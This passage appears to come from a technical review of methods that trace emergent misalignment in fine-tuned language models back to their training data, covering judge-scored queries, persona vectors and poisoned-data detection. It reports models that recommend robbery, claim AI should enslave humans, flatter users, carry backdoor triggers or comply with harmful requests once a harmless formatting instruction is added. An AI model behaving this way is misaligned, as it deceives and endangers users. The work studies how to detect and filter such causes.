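The derivation also settles two choices that a plain log-probability query leaves open. The answers must be on-policy, because the average is over this model's own answers. Each answer's log-probability must be summed over its tokens, because dividing by length would give the gradient of a different quantity. Bergson, the attribution library that Paulo and colleagues used, handles queries that come with scores through the loss of Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by length.

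### Centering the scores

Four sampled answers to one prompt might receive misalignment scores of 9, 1, 1 and 1. If these scores are used directly as weights, the query gradient points toward making all four answers more probable, including the three harmless ones, because every weight is positive. In the exact formula this doesn't affect the result, because probabilities add up to one and the model can't make every answer more probable at once. With only four samples, the unwanted parts don't reliably cancel. The estimate would also change if the judge scored the same answers on a scale from 10 to 19 instead of 0 to 9.

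Centering subtracts the prompt's average score from each score. The mean here is 3, so the weights become +6, −2, −2 and −2. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged except for a scale factor. The probabilities of all answers sum to one, so the average of ∇log Pr over the model's answers is the gradient of a constant, which is zero. Subtracting a fixed number from every score therefore doesn't change the expected gradient. But the sample mean includes the score of the answer it is subtracted from, so centering multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/k, where k is the number of sampled answers. With ten answers, this factor is 0.9 for every prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

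The two-answer model illustrates the benefit of centering. Its true gradient is 1.5, and a sample of four answers usually contains at most two robbery replies.

| Robbery replies among four | Chance | Scores | Estimate without centering | Estimate with centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 42% | 9, 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 21% | 9, 9, 1, 1 | 3.25 | 2 |

Centering makes a sample of four harmless answers contribute nothing. Without it, the sample produces a negative gradient, which would attribute misalignment to a training example that made those answers more probable.

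The second benefit is that centering removes what the answers have in common. Suppose all four gradients share a component u, which covers writing in English, giving advice and talking about money. Its total weight is 6 − 2 − 2 − 2 = 0, so u cancels. This leaves six times the difference between the gradient of the misaligned answer and the average gradient of the three aligned ones. A centered judge query is therefore a contrastive log-probability query that uses the model's own answers, the combination that Nautiyal's test of a planted word did not include.

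Paulo and colleagues score alignment instead of misalignment, from 0 for the worst answers to 9 for the best. On that scale the same answers would score 0, 8, 8 and 8, which center to −6, +2, +2 and +2, the same weights with the sign reversed. They center within each question, which matters because questions differ in how much misbehavior they provoke. Their fine-tuned models misbehave most often on questions about safety, such as how to put out burning oil. If they had centered all 440 scores on one overall mean, answers about emergencies would mostly have fallen on the misaligned side of it, and the query would partly have measured whether an answer discusses emergencies.

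Centering removes only what the answers to a prompt share. If the misaligned answers are also shorter, blunter or more confident than the aligned ones, those differences stay in the gradient. Averaging over 44 questions mostly cancels differences specific to one prompt, but not those that accompany misalignment across all the prompts.

### Ranking and retraining on bad advice

Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI have run the fullest test so far of a judge-based query for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on wrong career advice and used Qwen 3 32B, a larger open model, to score its answers. To get fractional scores, they averaged the possible digits, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, instead of taking the most likely digit. They centered the scores, used them to weight the gradients of all 440 answers, combined these gradients into one query, and ranked the training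 examples against it. In the filter-and-retrain test, they trained twelve models per condition, using four random initializations and three orderings of the data.

Removing the most influential fifth of the data lowered the misalignment rate from about 45% to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The two resulting datasets were the same size and contained only bad advice, but their misalignment rates differed by about 15 points. The ranking also separated the most and least influential data in tests on automotive and educational advice.

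Removing the 1,180 least influential examples of bad advice made the model worse, but training on them alone still produced misalignment. Both findings make sense if these examples teach a mild form of bad advice. The original model was almost always aligned, so mildly bad advice made it worse. In the full mixture, the same examples probably made the model less likely to give the more flagrantly bad answers that the rest taught. The examples fit this explanation. One of the most influential tells a mobile developer who wants to move into research to wait for NASA to invite them to be a lead scientist, while one of the least influential tells an experienced business analyst to take a beginners' Excel class.

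Training on small selections of the data separated the models much more than removing examples did. Each selection was 5% of the data, which is 295 examples or about 19 training steps. A model trained on 295 random examples was slightly more misaligned than one trained on all 5,900. The misalignment rate reached as much as 60% with a selection from the top of a ranking, and was 20% with one from the bottom. This gap was 40 points, compared with 15 for removal. The difference is not surprising, because models trained after a removal still share most of their examples, while selections from opposite ends of a ranking have none in common.

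A single pass over 1% of the data, 59 examples, caused little misalignment. Paulo and colleagues repeated each selection until the number of updates matched the full run, so the model saw each example about a hundred times. With this repetition, the top 1% produced most of the full run's misalignment rate, while the bottom 1% barely raised the rate. Training length therefore does not explain the difference between the two selections.

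To check the middle of the ranking, Paulo and colleagues trained models on separate tenths of the sorted list, and these models also differed widely. Training on the most influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower.

It is less clear what the ranking measures. Training on the least influential fifth also reduced misalignment on career advice itself, from about 95% to slightly below 80%. Part of the difference in broad misalignment may therefore reflect how strongly an example teaches the narrow task, and a query made of off-domain questions can't separate that from how readily the lesson generalizes to other domains. Paulo and colleagues also had a language model rate each training example for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the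 user. Influence correlated moderately with wrongness and overconfidence. Choosing data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence, so the influence ranking reflects something that the five ratings miss.

These results support the judge's score as a workable φ, but they don't show that the judge was necessary, because every gradient-based ranking in the study used the same centered query. Comparing it with a plain log-probability query on only the same misaligned answers would have shown how much the contrast and the grading contributed.

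### When misbehavior is rare

Paulo and colleagues worked with models that misbehaved nearly half the time, which suits this method well. At a misalignment rate of 1%, the chance that none of ten sampled answers is misaligned is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If the judge gives all ten the same score, every centered weight is zero and the question contributes nothing to the query. About four of the 44 questions would yield a misaligned answer, and the ranking would depend on the wording of those few replies.

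Real judges rarely give ten identical scores, particularly if the scores are averages over digits. The other 40 questions would therefore contribute small differences, such as 8.9 versus 8.6, that have little to do with misalignment. A query built from them would trace whatever makes the judge score one harmless answer slightly higher than another.

Even the exact gradient shrinks as the behavior becomes rare. In the model with two answers, it equals 8r(1 − r), where r is the probability of the robbery reply, so it is 2 when r is 50% and about 0.08 when r is 1%. It also shrinks as r approaches 100%, so a question that always gets a misaligned answer adds as little as one that never does.

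One remedy is to sample more answers, but if 1% of replies are misaligned, it takes 299 answers per question to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. For 44 questions, the judge would have to score more than 13,000 answers. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a critique of research that describes AI failures in human terms, recommends reporting how rare a behavior is and considering special techniques for estimating the probabilities of rare outputs. Another option is to change the prompts until the behavior is common. *Conditional misalignment* found such prompts for models that looked aligned on the standard questions, but the query then traces the model's behavior under a coding system prompt, and that behavior might have other causes. A log-probability query on misaligned answers from elsewhere avoids the sampling problem, but it measures wording that isn't the model's own.

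### The judge as a measuring instrument

The derivation treats R as given, so any fault in the judge affects φ. Gupta and colleagues scored the same answers with different judge settings. For answers from a Llama model they had fine-tuned on 5,000 harmless conversations about unpopular tastes in art and music, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge model and on whether answers exactly at the threshold counted as misaligned.

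The threshold alone had an even larger effect for a model that another research group had fine-tuned on bad legal advice. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. Gupta and colleagues obtained a misalignment rate of 26.87% under that rule and 42.00% when a score of exactly 30 also counted. Judges tend to give round scores, and roughly 15% of the answers evidently scored exactly 30. With probability-weighted scores, which almost never fall exactly on a whole number, the rate was 32.71% under both rules.

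A query based on the average score has no threshold, so this problem can affect only the rate that researchers use to test the ranking, not the ranking itself. But the ranking and the test then use different measures. A training example that shifts many answers from 9 to 5 on Paulo and colleagues' scale raises the average misalignment without moving any answer below 3. One could trace the rate instead by setting R to 1 for answers under the threshold and to 0 for the others, since the derivation works for any score. But yes-or-no scores make ties far more common, and ties contribute nothing. Paulo and colleagues report that their findings looked much the same with a slightly different threshold or with the average score, which suggests that the mismatch did little harm in their case.

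Changing the judge model can change the measured misalignment rate. On the answers from the model trained on artistic tastes, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini and keeping the same threshold rule raised the rate from 3.72% to 8.02%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that such percentages are not comparable between studies with different judges. Attribution is less sensitive to the choice of judge, because centering removes a constant difference in severity, and multiplying all the scores by the same factor only rescales the influence of every example. It depends more on whether two judges rank the ten answers to a question in a similar order. Paulo and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.9 between the scores of their judge and those of GPT-4.1 mini. This is reassuring, but some of the correlation may come from both judges giving worse scores on the same questions, and centering removes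 those differences between questions.

#### Incoherent answers

Fine-tuning can also damage a model, and a judge may give garbled answers low alignment scores even when they express nothing harmful. Studies therefore commonly use a second judge to score coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives the usual rule, which counts an answer as misaligned only if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is above 50. Paulo and colleagues state a rule with only an alignment condition. If a query includes garbled answers, the attribution method could rank a training example that teaches the model to ramble as a cause of misalignment.

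Gupta and colleagues sampled 1,200 answers from the model trained on artistic tastes, and 282 failed the coherence test, about five times as many as the 54 that were coherent and misaligned. Those 54 were 5.88% of the coherent answers, even though the training data was harmless. The rate was 4.52% after training on a second harmless dataset, of ordinary questions with a scatological theme. Some of what a judge counts as misalignment may therefore come simply from fine-tuning on unusual text.

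One can handle incoherence by dropping the incoherent answers and centering the remaining scores on their own mean. Up to a positive factor for each question, this gives the gradient of the average score among coherent answers, so a training example gets no credit for making the model incoherent. Code and refusals are harder to handle. The alignment judge in *Conditional misalignment* could return the label "CODE" or "REFUSAL" instead of a number, and another judge checked whether the model had answered an ordinary question with code. A count can leave such answers out, but a query has to give them a weight, and if that weight is zero, the attribution misses the examples that taught the model to answer with code.

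#### Leading instructions

In many studies of emergent misalignment, the judge prompt mentions another model and adds, "I am worried it might be harmful for humans." Gupta and colleagues object that this sentence encourages the judge to find harm, since language models respond to how a question is framed, but they did not test its effect. Paulo and colleagues deleted the sentence and scored the answers again. The scores did not change substantially, so they kept it for consistency with earlier work. They tested only one judge and one sentence, and they left in the prompt's closing line, "we want to make sure we don't miss any harmful cases."

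Centering removes the effect of a leading instruction that makes the judge score every answer more harshly. An instruction that makes the judge harsher only on particular content, such as a model talking about its own wishes, is more worrying. It would create score differences between answers to the same question, and those differences would enter the query as if they reflected misalignment.

#### Agreement with people

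The most direct way to check a judge is to compare it with human readers. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) did this for Claude Opus 4.8 on 320 answers, with readers who did not know which experimental condition each answer came from. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.871. The judge agreed with people on 85.1% of the answers they considered misaligned and 98.9% of those they considered aligned. The misalignment rate reported by such a judge will usually be a little low.

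Missing a misaligned answer does more damage in a query than in a count. Suppose two of four answers are misaligned and the judge correctly scores the four 9, 9, 1 and 1. The centered weights are +4, +4, −4 and −4. If the judge misses the second answer, the scores are 9, 1, 1 and 1, and that answer's weight changes from +4 to −2. The misaligned answer now counts as an example of good behavior in the query, and training examples that promote it lose influence.

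A judge's agreement with human labels also depends on the kind of misbehavior. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark that splits emergent misalignment into separate behaviors, compares several judges with human labels on each one. For hallucination, the kappa was 0.706 for one judge and 0.894 for another, both with wide margins of error. An average over all behaviors could hide that a judge is good at spotting dangerous medical advice but poor at spotting invented facts. With such a judge, the ranking would favor the training examples behind the behaviors it spots most reliably.

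High agreement between a judge and human readers doesn't show that they were asked a sensible question. Gupta and colleagues examined DeceptionBench, a test of deceptive behavior whose makers claim that its judge agrees with people 97.1% of the time. In 27 of its 150 scenarios, at least one version of the prompt left out a fact the model needed for its answer to count as deliberate deception, so the judge was scoring the answer against information the model hadn't been given.

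The filter-and-retrain test may not expose this kind of fault if the same judge grades the retrained models. For example, a judge might give blunt answers worse scores regardless of their content. The query would then rank blunt training examples as the most influential, removing them would make the model politer, and the judge's scores would show less misalignment. Grading the retrained models with a different judge, or having people read a sample of their answers, would catch the error as long as they did not share the first judge's bias.

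## Tracing a direction inside the model

Log-probability queries and judge-based queries both trace misbehavior through particular answers. But a model that recommends a robbery to one user, praises the Nazis to another and tells a third that AI should enslave humans seems to have a single fault, even though the three replies share few words. If one feature inside the model produces all of them, tracing that feature should lead to the training examples behind the whole pattern. Kowal and colleagues make this case for sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. Sycophantic replies vary so much that no single one represents the trait, and a query built from one reply also traces the parts of that reply unrelated to sycophancy.

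Kowal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model fine-tuned on misaligned opinions that was asked how to get revenge on someone. It recommended a black-market weapon and mentioned identity checks, privacy and freedom-of-speech laws. They grouped the training examples by concept and traced which groups had the most influence. When they traced the probability of the reply, the top groups were about legal terms, tax relief and food. When they traced an "evil" direction inside the model, the top groups were about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. This comparison covers only one reply. They also report that the top group for the "evil" direction scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top group for the reply's probability, but the two scores measure different quantities in different units, so the ratio means little.

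### Finding the direction

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers represents every token as a list of a few thousand numbers, called an activation. A direction is a vector v of the same length. The measurement function is the dot product of v with the activation a on a query q, usually averaged over the tokens of the answer:

φ(θ) = v · a(q; θ)

The quantity φ is large when the activation points along v. Because v stays fixed while the parameters θ vary, φ changes smoothly with θ, and one can differentiate it without the sampling technique that a judge's score requires.

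Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as directions that correspond to character traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applies the method to 53 traits and describes the steps. One writes instructions that ask the model to show a trait, such as "evil", and others that ask it not to, then has the model answer questions under both and averages the activations at a chosen layer over each answer's tokens. The persona vector is the mean of these averages for answers that show the trait minus the mean for those that don't.

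Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with a mean of (5, 2) over the evil answers and (1, 2) over the others. The persona vector would be the difference between the means, (4, 0). The second number, which might be high for any English text, cancels. Centering a judge's scores removes shared content from a query in a similar way. Both methods can also pick up unrelated differences between the answers. If the evil answers are more theatrical than the others, for example, the vector points partly toward theatrical language.

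To check that a vector controls the trait, researchers add a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes and see whether the trait appears. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, this steering considerably strengthened exaggeration, impoliteness and hallucination but barely changed behaviors the models already showed by default. The best layer for steering was usually the 20th in one model and the 15th in the other, so anyone building φ from a persona vector has to choose a layer as well as a trait.

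The evidence that such directions matter for emergent misalignment comes mainly from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI study that produced the GPT-4o model with the wrong advice about cars. Wang and colleagues searched for directions with a sparse autoencoder instead of starting from a named trait. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a very large stock, in this case 2.1 million. They compared how active each direction was on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, then steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. Ten of these controlled misalignment most strongly.

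The leading feature responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary web text, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In both cases, they limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including bad ones. They think fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars strengthens a bad character because that makes the wrong advice more probable, and the character's other behaviors become more probable too.

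This is the best argument for tracing a direction, because changing the direction in the experiment changed the behavior. Wang and colleagues also found that when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad code or bad health advice, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, while the misalignment score was still 0%. A judge-based query would have almost no misaligned answers to trace in such a model, but the activation along v has a value and a gradient for every answer, including the harmless ones.

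However, the same study is the best argument against relying on a single vector. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it less accurate, while steering with a sarcasm feature increased factual errors. Different training sets produced different mixtures of misbehavior, none of which matched the effect of any one feature. Paulo and colleagues note that steering against these features reduces misalignment but does not remove it. A query made from one vector therefore traces only the part of the misbehavior that the vector represents, so a training example that mainly teaches the model to invent facts could score near zero.

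Zeng and colleagues caution that successful steering doesn't show that a vector is the only or the complete representation of a trait. Two vectors that steer equally well could therefore rank the training examples differently, and steering results would give no reason to prefer either ranking. Extraction can also fail because a model with strong safety training may refuse to write answers that show the trait. A vector from a related, less restricted model can sometimes be used instead.

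### Two uses of the same vector

A vector v can be used in attribution in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both end in a dot product with v.

One way to trace a direction v is to use it as a query. The gradient of v · a(q) replaces ∇φ in the influence score. The score then estimates whether extra weight on a training example would move the model's activations toward v when it answers q, without comparing the example's own activations with v.

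The other way is to run the training example's text through the model and take the dot product of its activations with v. This projection measures whether the text displays the trait, and it requires no query or influence formula.

One of Kowal and colleagues' datasets shows why the difference matters. One of its problems asks how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. The flawed answer doubles 48 instead of halving it, giving a total of 144 rather than 72. Nothing in this text is evil, so its projection onto an "evil" vector should be small. Only the influence score attempts to estimate whether training on a few thousand such answers would make the model more evil. In emergent misalignment, the training examples and the resulting misbehavior are by definition about different things, so this is where the two uses are most likely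 to give different results.

### From Concept Influence to a plain projection

Kowal and colleagues call the first use Concept Influence. They derive the second from it through a series of simplifications, which would explain why projections often work despite needing little compute. The mathematics supports some of these steps much better than others.

**The gradient of the direction.** Write J_q for the matrix of derivatives of the query's activation with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule, ∇φ = J_qᵀ v, and the influence score becomes

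score(z) = −vᵀ J_q H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

This derivation drops no terms from the influence formula. For the layers up to the one where v sits, a log-probability query has the same form, with v replaced by the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to the activation. That gradient depends on the exact words of the answer, while v is the same for every answer. The words still matter a little when v is used, because J_q depends on the query's text. Because φ is defined using the activation at one layer, which depends only on the parameters up to that layer, the influence score leaves out any effect a training example has on the layers above.

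**Curvature.** The second step sets H to the identity matrix. The gradient of the training loss also splits by the chain rule, into J_zᵀ g_z, where J_z is the matrix of derivatives for the training example and g_z is the gradient of its loss with respect to its own activation. This gives

score(z) ≈ −vᵀ M g_z, where M = J_q J_zᵀ

Dropping curvature is an approximation that has had mixed results in earlier work, according to Kowal and colleagues. Evidence from Grosse and colleagues and from Paulo and colleagues on plain dot products and cosines agrees with this.

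**Transfer between texts.** The matrix M has a useful interpretation. A small training step on the example changes the parameters in proportion to −J_zᵀ g_z, and this changes the activation on the query in proportion to −M g_z. M thus converts the push that an example gives to its own activation into the push that the query's activation receives. Kowal and colleagues set M to the identity "for efficiency", which leaves

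score(z) ≈ −v · g_z

Replacing M with the identity matrix is a heuristic with no mathematical argument behind it, and it removes the query from the score. It assumes that each example moves the model's activations on every question exactly as it moves them on its own text. But emergent misalignment is surprising because of how far the effects of training on math problems carry over to a question about ruling the world. M contains that information, which is lost when the identity matrix treats every example as if it carried over equally well.

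Kowal and colleagues start with a minus sign but omit it when they introduce Concept Influence, which gives +v · g_z. Read literally, that formula would give the highest rank to the examples that push the model away from the trait. With the sign restored, the formula uses −g_z, the change in the activation that would make the training answer more probable. The next step replaces this quantity.

**Projection difference.** In place of −g_z, Kowal and colleagues put the difference between two activations, one for the training answer and one for the answer that the model itself would give to the same prompt:

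score(z) ∝ v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

This is the projection difference that Chen and colleagues had already proposed for predicting the effect of training data. The argument for the substitution is that a large loss gradient goes with a large gap between what the model would write and the text of the example. This intuition is reasonable, but it is a second heuristic, and the two quantities can differ. Suppose a training answer opens with a sneer, after which the model can predict every word of the nasty reply. Almost all of the loss gradient then comes from the opening words, while the activations differ from those of a polite reply throughout.

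**Vector filter.** The last simplification drops the model's own answer, which leaves v · a(training answer). This saves the time of generating an answer to every training prompt but, as Kowal and colleagues acknowledge, discards information about what the model would have done anyway. For example, one training prompt might ask for a villain's monologue, with the training answer projecting at 5 and the model's own answer at 4.5. Another might ask for advice on a quarrel, with projections of 3 and 0. The projection differences are 0.5 and 3, so that method ranks the quarrel first. The vector filter ranks the monologue first, although training on it would teach the model almost nothing new.

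Kowal and colleagues describe the two projection scores as first-order approximations of Concept Influence. That description fits the removal of curvature, but setting M to the identity and replacing a gradient with a difference of activations do not come from truncating a series expansion. The paper gives no bound on the error these two changes cause, so only experiments can show whether the final scores still track influence.

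### Filtering and retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested the four scores on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned each model separately on four datasets, for one pass each. Half of each dataset was benign, and the other half was misaligned opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice or flawed solutions to GSM8K school math problems. A judge rated the fine-tuned models from 0 to 100 on two traits, evil and sycophancy. The researchers then ranked the examples with each method, removed the top or bottom of the ranking, and retrained.

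| Model and trait | Which methods did best | How ordinary influence functions compared |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, evil | Concept Influence, on all four datasets | Worse than the projections on opinions and medical advice, better on flawed math |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | Projection difference, on opinions and medical advice | Worse than Concept Influence and projection difference on every dataset |
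| Llama 3.1 8B, both traits | Methods that use the vector, with the vector filter strong on opinions and medical advice for sycophancy | Worse than the methods that use the vector |

Insecure code did not make Llama misaligned, so that dataset provides little evidence about the methods on that model. On Qwen, the full insecure-code mixture produced an evil score of about 1, and training on only the most influential examples raised the score to about 10. Across the datasets, training on the top 10 to 20% of examples could produce a substantially more evil model than training on the full mixture.

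The simple projections did poorly on the flawed math data. The vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples, and the projection difference was less reliable than the gradient-based methods. Kowal and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the training subject and the test questions. The derivation suggests a more specific reason. An arithmetic mistake doesn't look evil, so its activation is not expected to point along v. The matrix M could have captured the mistake's effect on other answers, but the projections replace M with the identity. They did well on bad medical advice and bigoted opinions, whose text displays something close to the trait. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, for instance by computing M for the math examples.

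The sycophancy result fits the last step of the derivation. Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic before fine-tuning, scoring about 5. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the model's own answer helped because it separated examples that would make the model more sycophantic from those that only matched what it already did.

These results favor the direction over the plain log-probability, but the comparison is narrow. The study's ordinary influence functions traced the log-probability of the one or five worst answers, without subtracting any aligned answers. Paulo and colleagues' centered query, built from 440 graded answers, also removes what all answers have in common, but no one has compared it with Concept Influence on the same data. Some of the direction's advantage may therefore come from the contrast used to build the persona vector, and a log-probability or judge-based query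 could also include such a contrast.

Half-benign data also makes the task easier, because a method can score well by separating good examples from bad ones without identifying which bad examples matter most. Paulo and colleagues trained a model on an even mixture of good and bad career advice and ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text and uses no information about the trained model. WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, and filtering by its ratings changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering by EK-FAC influence scores did. When all the advice was bad, WildGuard did worse than the influence scores.

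#### The judge's part in the measurement

Tracing a direction inside the model did not avoid reliance on the judge in this experiment. Both gradient-based methods need query texts, which Kowal and colleagues took from the fine-tuned model's evaluation answers. They ranked the answers by the judge's score for the trait and averaged the gradients over the top one or the top five. The judge's scores therefore determined the answers on which they measured the activation along v. The judge also graded the retrained models, so retraining might again fail to expose a bias in the judge.

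The judge also affects the persona vector v. In Chen and colleagues' method, which Kowal and colleagues follow, a judge scores the answers generated for extracting the vector, and only those that clearly show or clearly lack the trait are used to compute v. The projection difference and the vector filter use no queries, but they still depend on the judge because they use v.

The judge still has less influence here than when its score is φ, because it only selects texts and its scores don't weight the gradients. Using one query answer or five made little difference, which suggests that Concept Influence is not very sensitive to the choice among the worst answers. But agreement between a ranking based on v and a judge-based ranking would be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements, because both rankings depend on the judge.

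#### Run times

Kowal and colleagues timed the methods on 1,000 examples from the misaligned opinions. These times exclude computing the inverse Hessian, which the gradient-based methods also need.

| Method | Seconds per 1,000 examples | Needs the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 | No |
| Projection difference | 142 | No |
| Influence function | 1,161 | Yes |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | Yes |

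Concept Influence takes as much compute as an ordinary influence function because it still requires a gradient for each training example. For 5,900 examples, Concept Influence would take almost two hours and the vector filter less than six minutes. The filter's projections also work on the original model, so a developer can screen data before fine-tuning, whereas the gradient-based methods can only explain a model after it has been fine-tuned.

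#### Real conversations

Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant Conversations, a public set of conversations that people wrote and annotated, about 2 to 3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning the base model Qwen2-7B on all of the English conversations raised its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to about 2.3. They then trained on only the conversations predicted to contribute least to the evil trait.

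The vector filter, the most heuristic score and the one that needs the least compute, performed best on the most realistic data. With the safest 5% of the data, the model reached the same conversation score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions at very small fractions, though within the error bars, and did better once the selection exceeded 10%. The vector filter's advantage is plausible if most of the harm in these conversations comes from toxic text, which a projection detects directly. But the whole difference is 1.5 points on a scale of 100, so the experiment is a better test of selecting data for useful, harmless conversation than of finding the causes of broad misalignment.

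### Projections in other hands

In a separate check on emergent misalignment, Rosser and Lee (*data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 benign conversations, and removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest. For their probe, they trained a simple classifier on model-written answers with high and low scores for the behavior and used the direction it learned. They scored each training example by projecting its activation onto this direction, much as the vector filter does. Their activation method compared the shift in a training example's activation during fine-tuning with the shift on queries that bring out the behavior.

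| Method | Bad examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | none | 18.7% |
| Random removal | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe projection | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 5,837 | 0% |

Here the projection clearly beat the influence score. Risky financial advice is openly bad, like the medical advice in Kowal and colleagues' tests, so a projection should do well on it. The activation method removed 191 fewer bad examples than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment, so the number of bad examples caught isn't enough to judge a ranking. However, Rosser and Lee report one figure for each method, and some of the gap may be variation between training runs. The best result came from a language model that read the training examples and used no direction.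 When Rosser and Lee tested ordinary behaviors that fine-tuning brings out, such as telling users that their feelings are valid, most of the methods did no better than random removal.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, used a direction on a much larger scale. They studied OLMo 2 7B after further training on 378,341 preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected answer, and the training makes the accepted answer more probable relative to the rejected one. After this training, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests that ended in a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit, but still refused the same requests without the instruction.

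They derived their direction from observed behavior, so it was not a persona vector, which is derived from the description of a trait. They took 150 prompts on which the model's answers had changed, subtracted the activation for the old answer from the activation for the new one, and averaged the differences. For every preference pair, they subtracted the activation for the rejected answer from the activation for the accepted one, then ranked the pairs by the cosine between this difference and the direction. All the activations came from the model before preference training.

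Preference data suits this approach better than ordinary fine-tuning data does. With ordinary data, the model has to generate its own answer to provide a comparison for the projection difference, whereas a preference pair already contains the comparison that the training uses. Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs and retraining from the earlier model lowered the rate of harmful answers by about 63%, and swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs lowered it by 78%. Both interventions worked better with this ranking than with a gradient-based ranking or a ranking by a language model. Scoring all the pairs cost about $30, against $320 for the gradients and $500 for the language model. The behavior was narrow, though, and in many of the responsible pairs the accepted answer complied with a harmful request, so the harmful training data again resembled the harmful behavior.

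### Representation gradient tracing

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also works with activations but does not trace a named trait. It gives every text a signature made of two vectors joined end to end. The first is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which summarizes what the model has read. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the answer, which gives the direction the activation would have to change to begin that answer. The method measures a training example's influence on a bad answer by the cosine between their signatures. It needs one backward pass per example and stores a small vector for each, so it avoids the billions of parameter gradients that ordinary influence functions require.

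The method identified planted data almost perfectly. In one test, Li and colleagues mixed 250 harmful examples into 4,750 harmless ones, fine-tuned three models, and traced each harmful answer back to the training examples. Between 98 and 100% of the 100 highest-ranked examples were harmful, compared with 43 to 56% for the best gradient-based method. When 5% of the data contained a hidden trigger phrase, the figure was essentially 100%, while the gradient-based methods did little better than chance.

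The planted data explains much of this, and the method may work poorly for emergent misalignment. Each signature joins a vector describing the prompt to a gradient, and the dot product of two signatures is the sum of the dot products of their parts. A training example can therefore score high because its prompt resembles the query's prompt, even if the gradients differ. In the influence of one token on another, the two similarities are multiplied, so both must be present. In Li and colleagues' tests, the harmful training prompts resembled the harmful test prompts, and the poisoned examples carried the same trigger as the test questions. When a model trained on wrong advice about cars recommends a bank robbery to someone short of money, the training prompt and the query have little in common, so the prompt half of the signature would help little. Li and colleagues measured how many planted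 examples the method retrieved but did not remove them and retrain, so the near-perfect figures show that it finds the planted data, not how much each example contributed to the behavior.

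## How much the ranking changes with the measurement

Researchers tracing the same misaligned model's behavior to its training data may ask the model different questions or compute different quantities from its answers. These choices need separate tests, because a ranking might change little with new questions but a great deal when a direction inside the model replaces a judge's score.

### Other questions, same judge

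Paulo and colleagues built their judge-based query from the same 44 questions that they later used to measure the misalignment rate, so the ranking might have suited only those questions. To check this, they recomputed the influence scores from answers to only 22 or 36 of the questions. They then trained models on separate tenths of the sorted list again and tested every model on all 44 questions. On automotive, career and educational advice, the misalignment rate rose with predicted influence in much the same way whether the query used 22, 36 or all 44 questions.

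The smallest query used only half of the test questions, so the ranking evidently doesn't depend on how particular questions are worded. The result is weaker evidence that the three queries lead to the same examples, because each tenth holds 590 examples, and two queries could order these differently without changing the average behavior of the model trained on them.

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found this kind of instability in another setting. Its method traces influence through weights on 75 features. When the evaluation used different samples of 2,000 prompts, the weights as a whole stayed similar, with cosines of about 0.8, but the five features with the largest weights overlapped by 0.25 to 0.67, where 1 means identical sets. In some samples, the difference in influence scores between labeled groups of data changed sign.

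Paulo and colleagues also sorted their questions into three groups of roughly equal size: persona and worldview (such as what the model would do as ruler of the world), everyday interpersonal advice (such as how to keep a neighbor off the lawn), and safety and harm (such as how to put out burning oil). They built a query from each group alone and tested the retrained models on all three. Every query worked reasonably well on every group, with a small advantage when the query and the test questions came from the same one. For example, the query built from persona questions helped to predict which career advice in the training data would make the model's answers to safety questions more dangerous.

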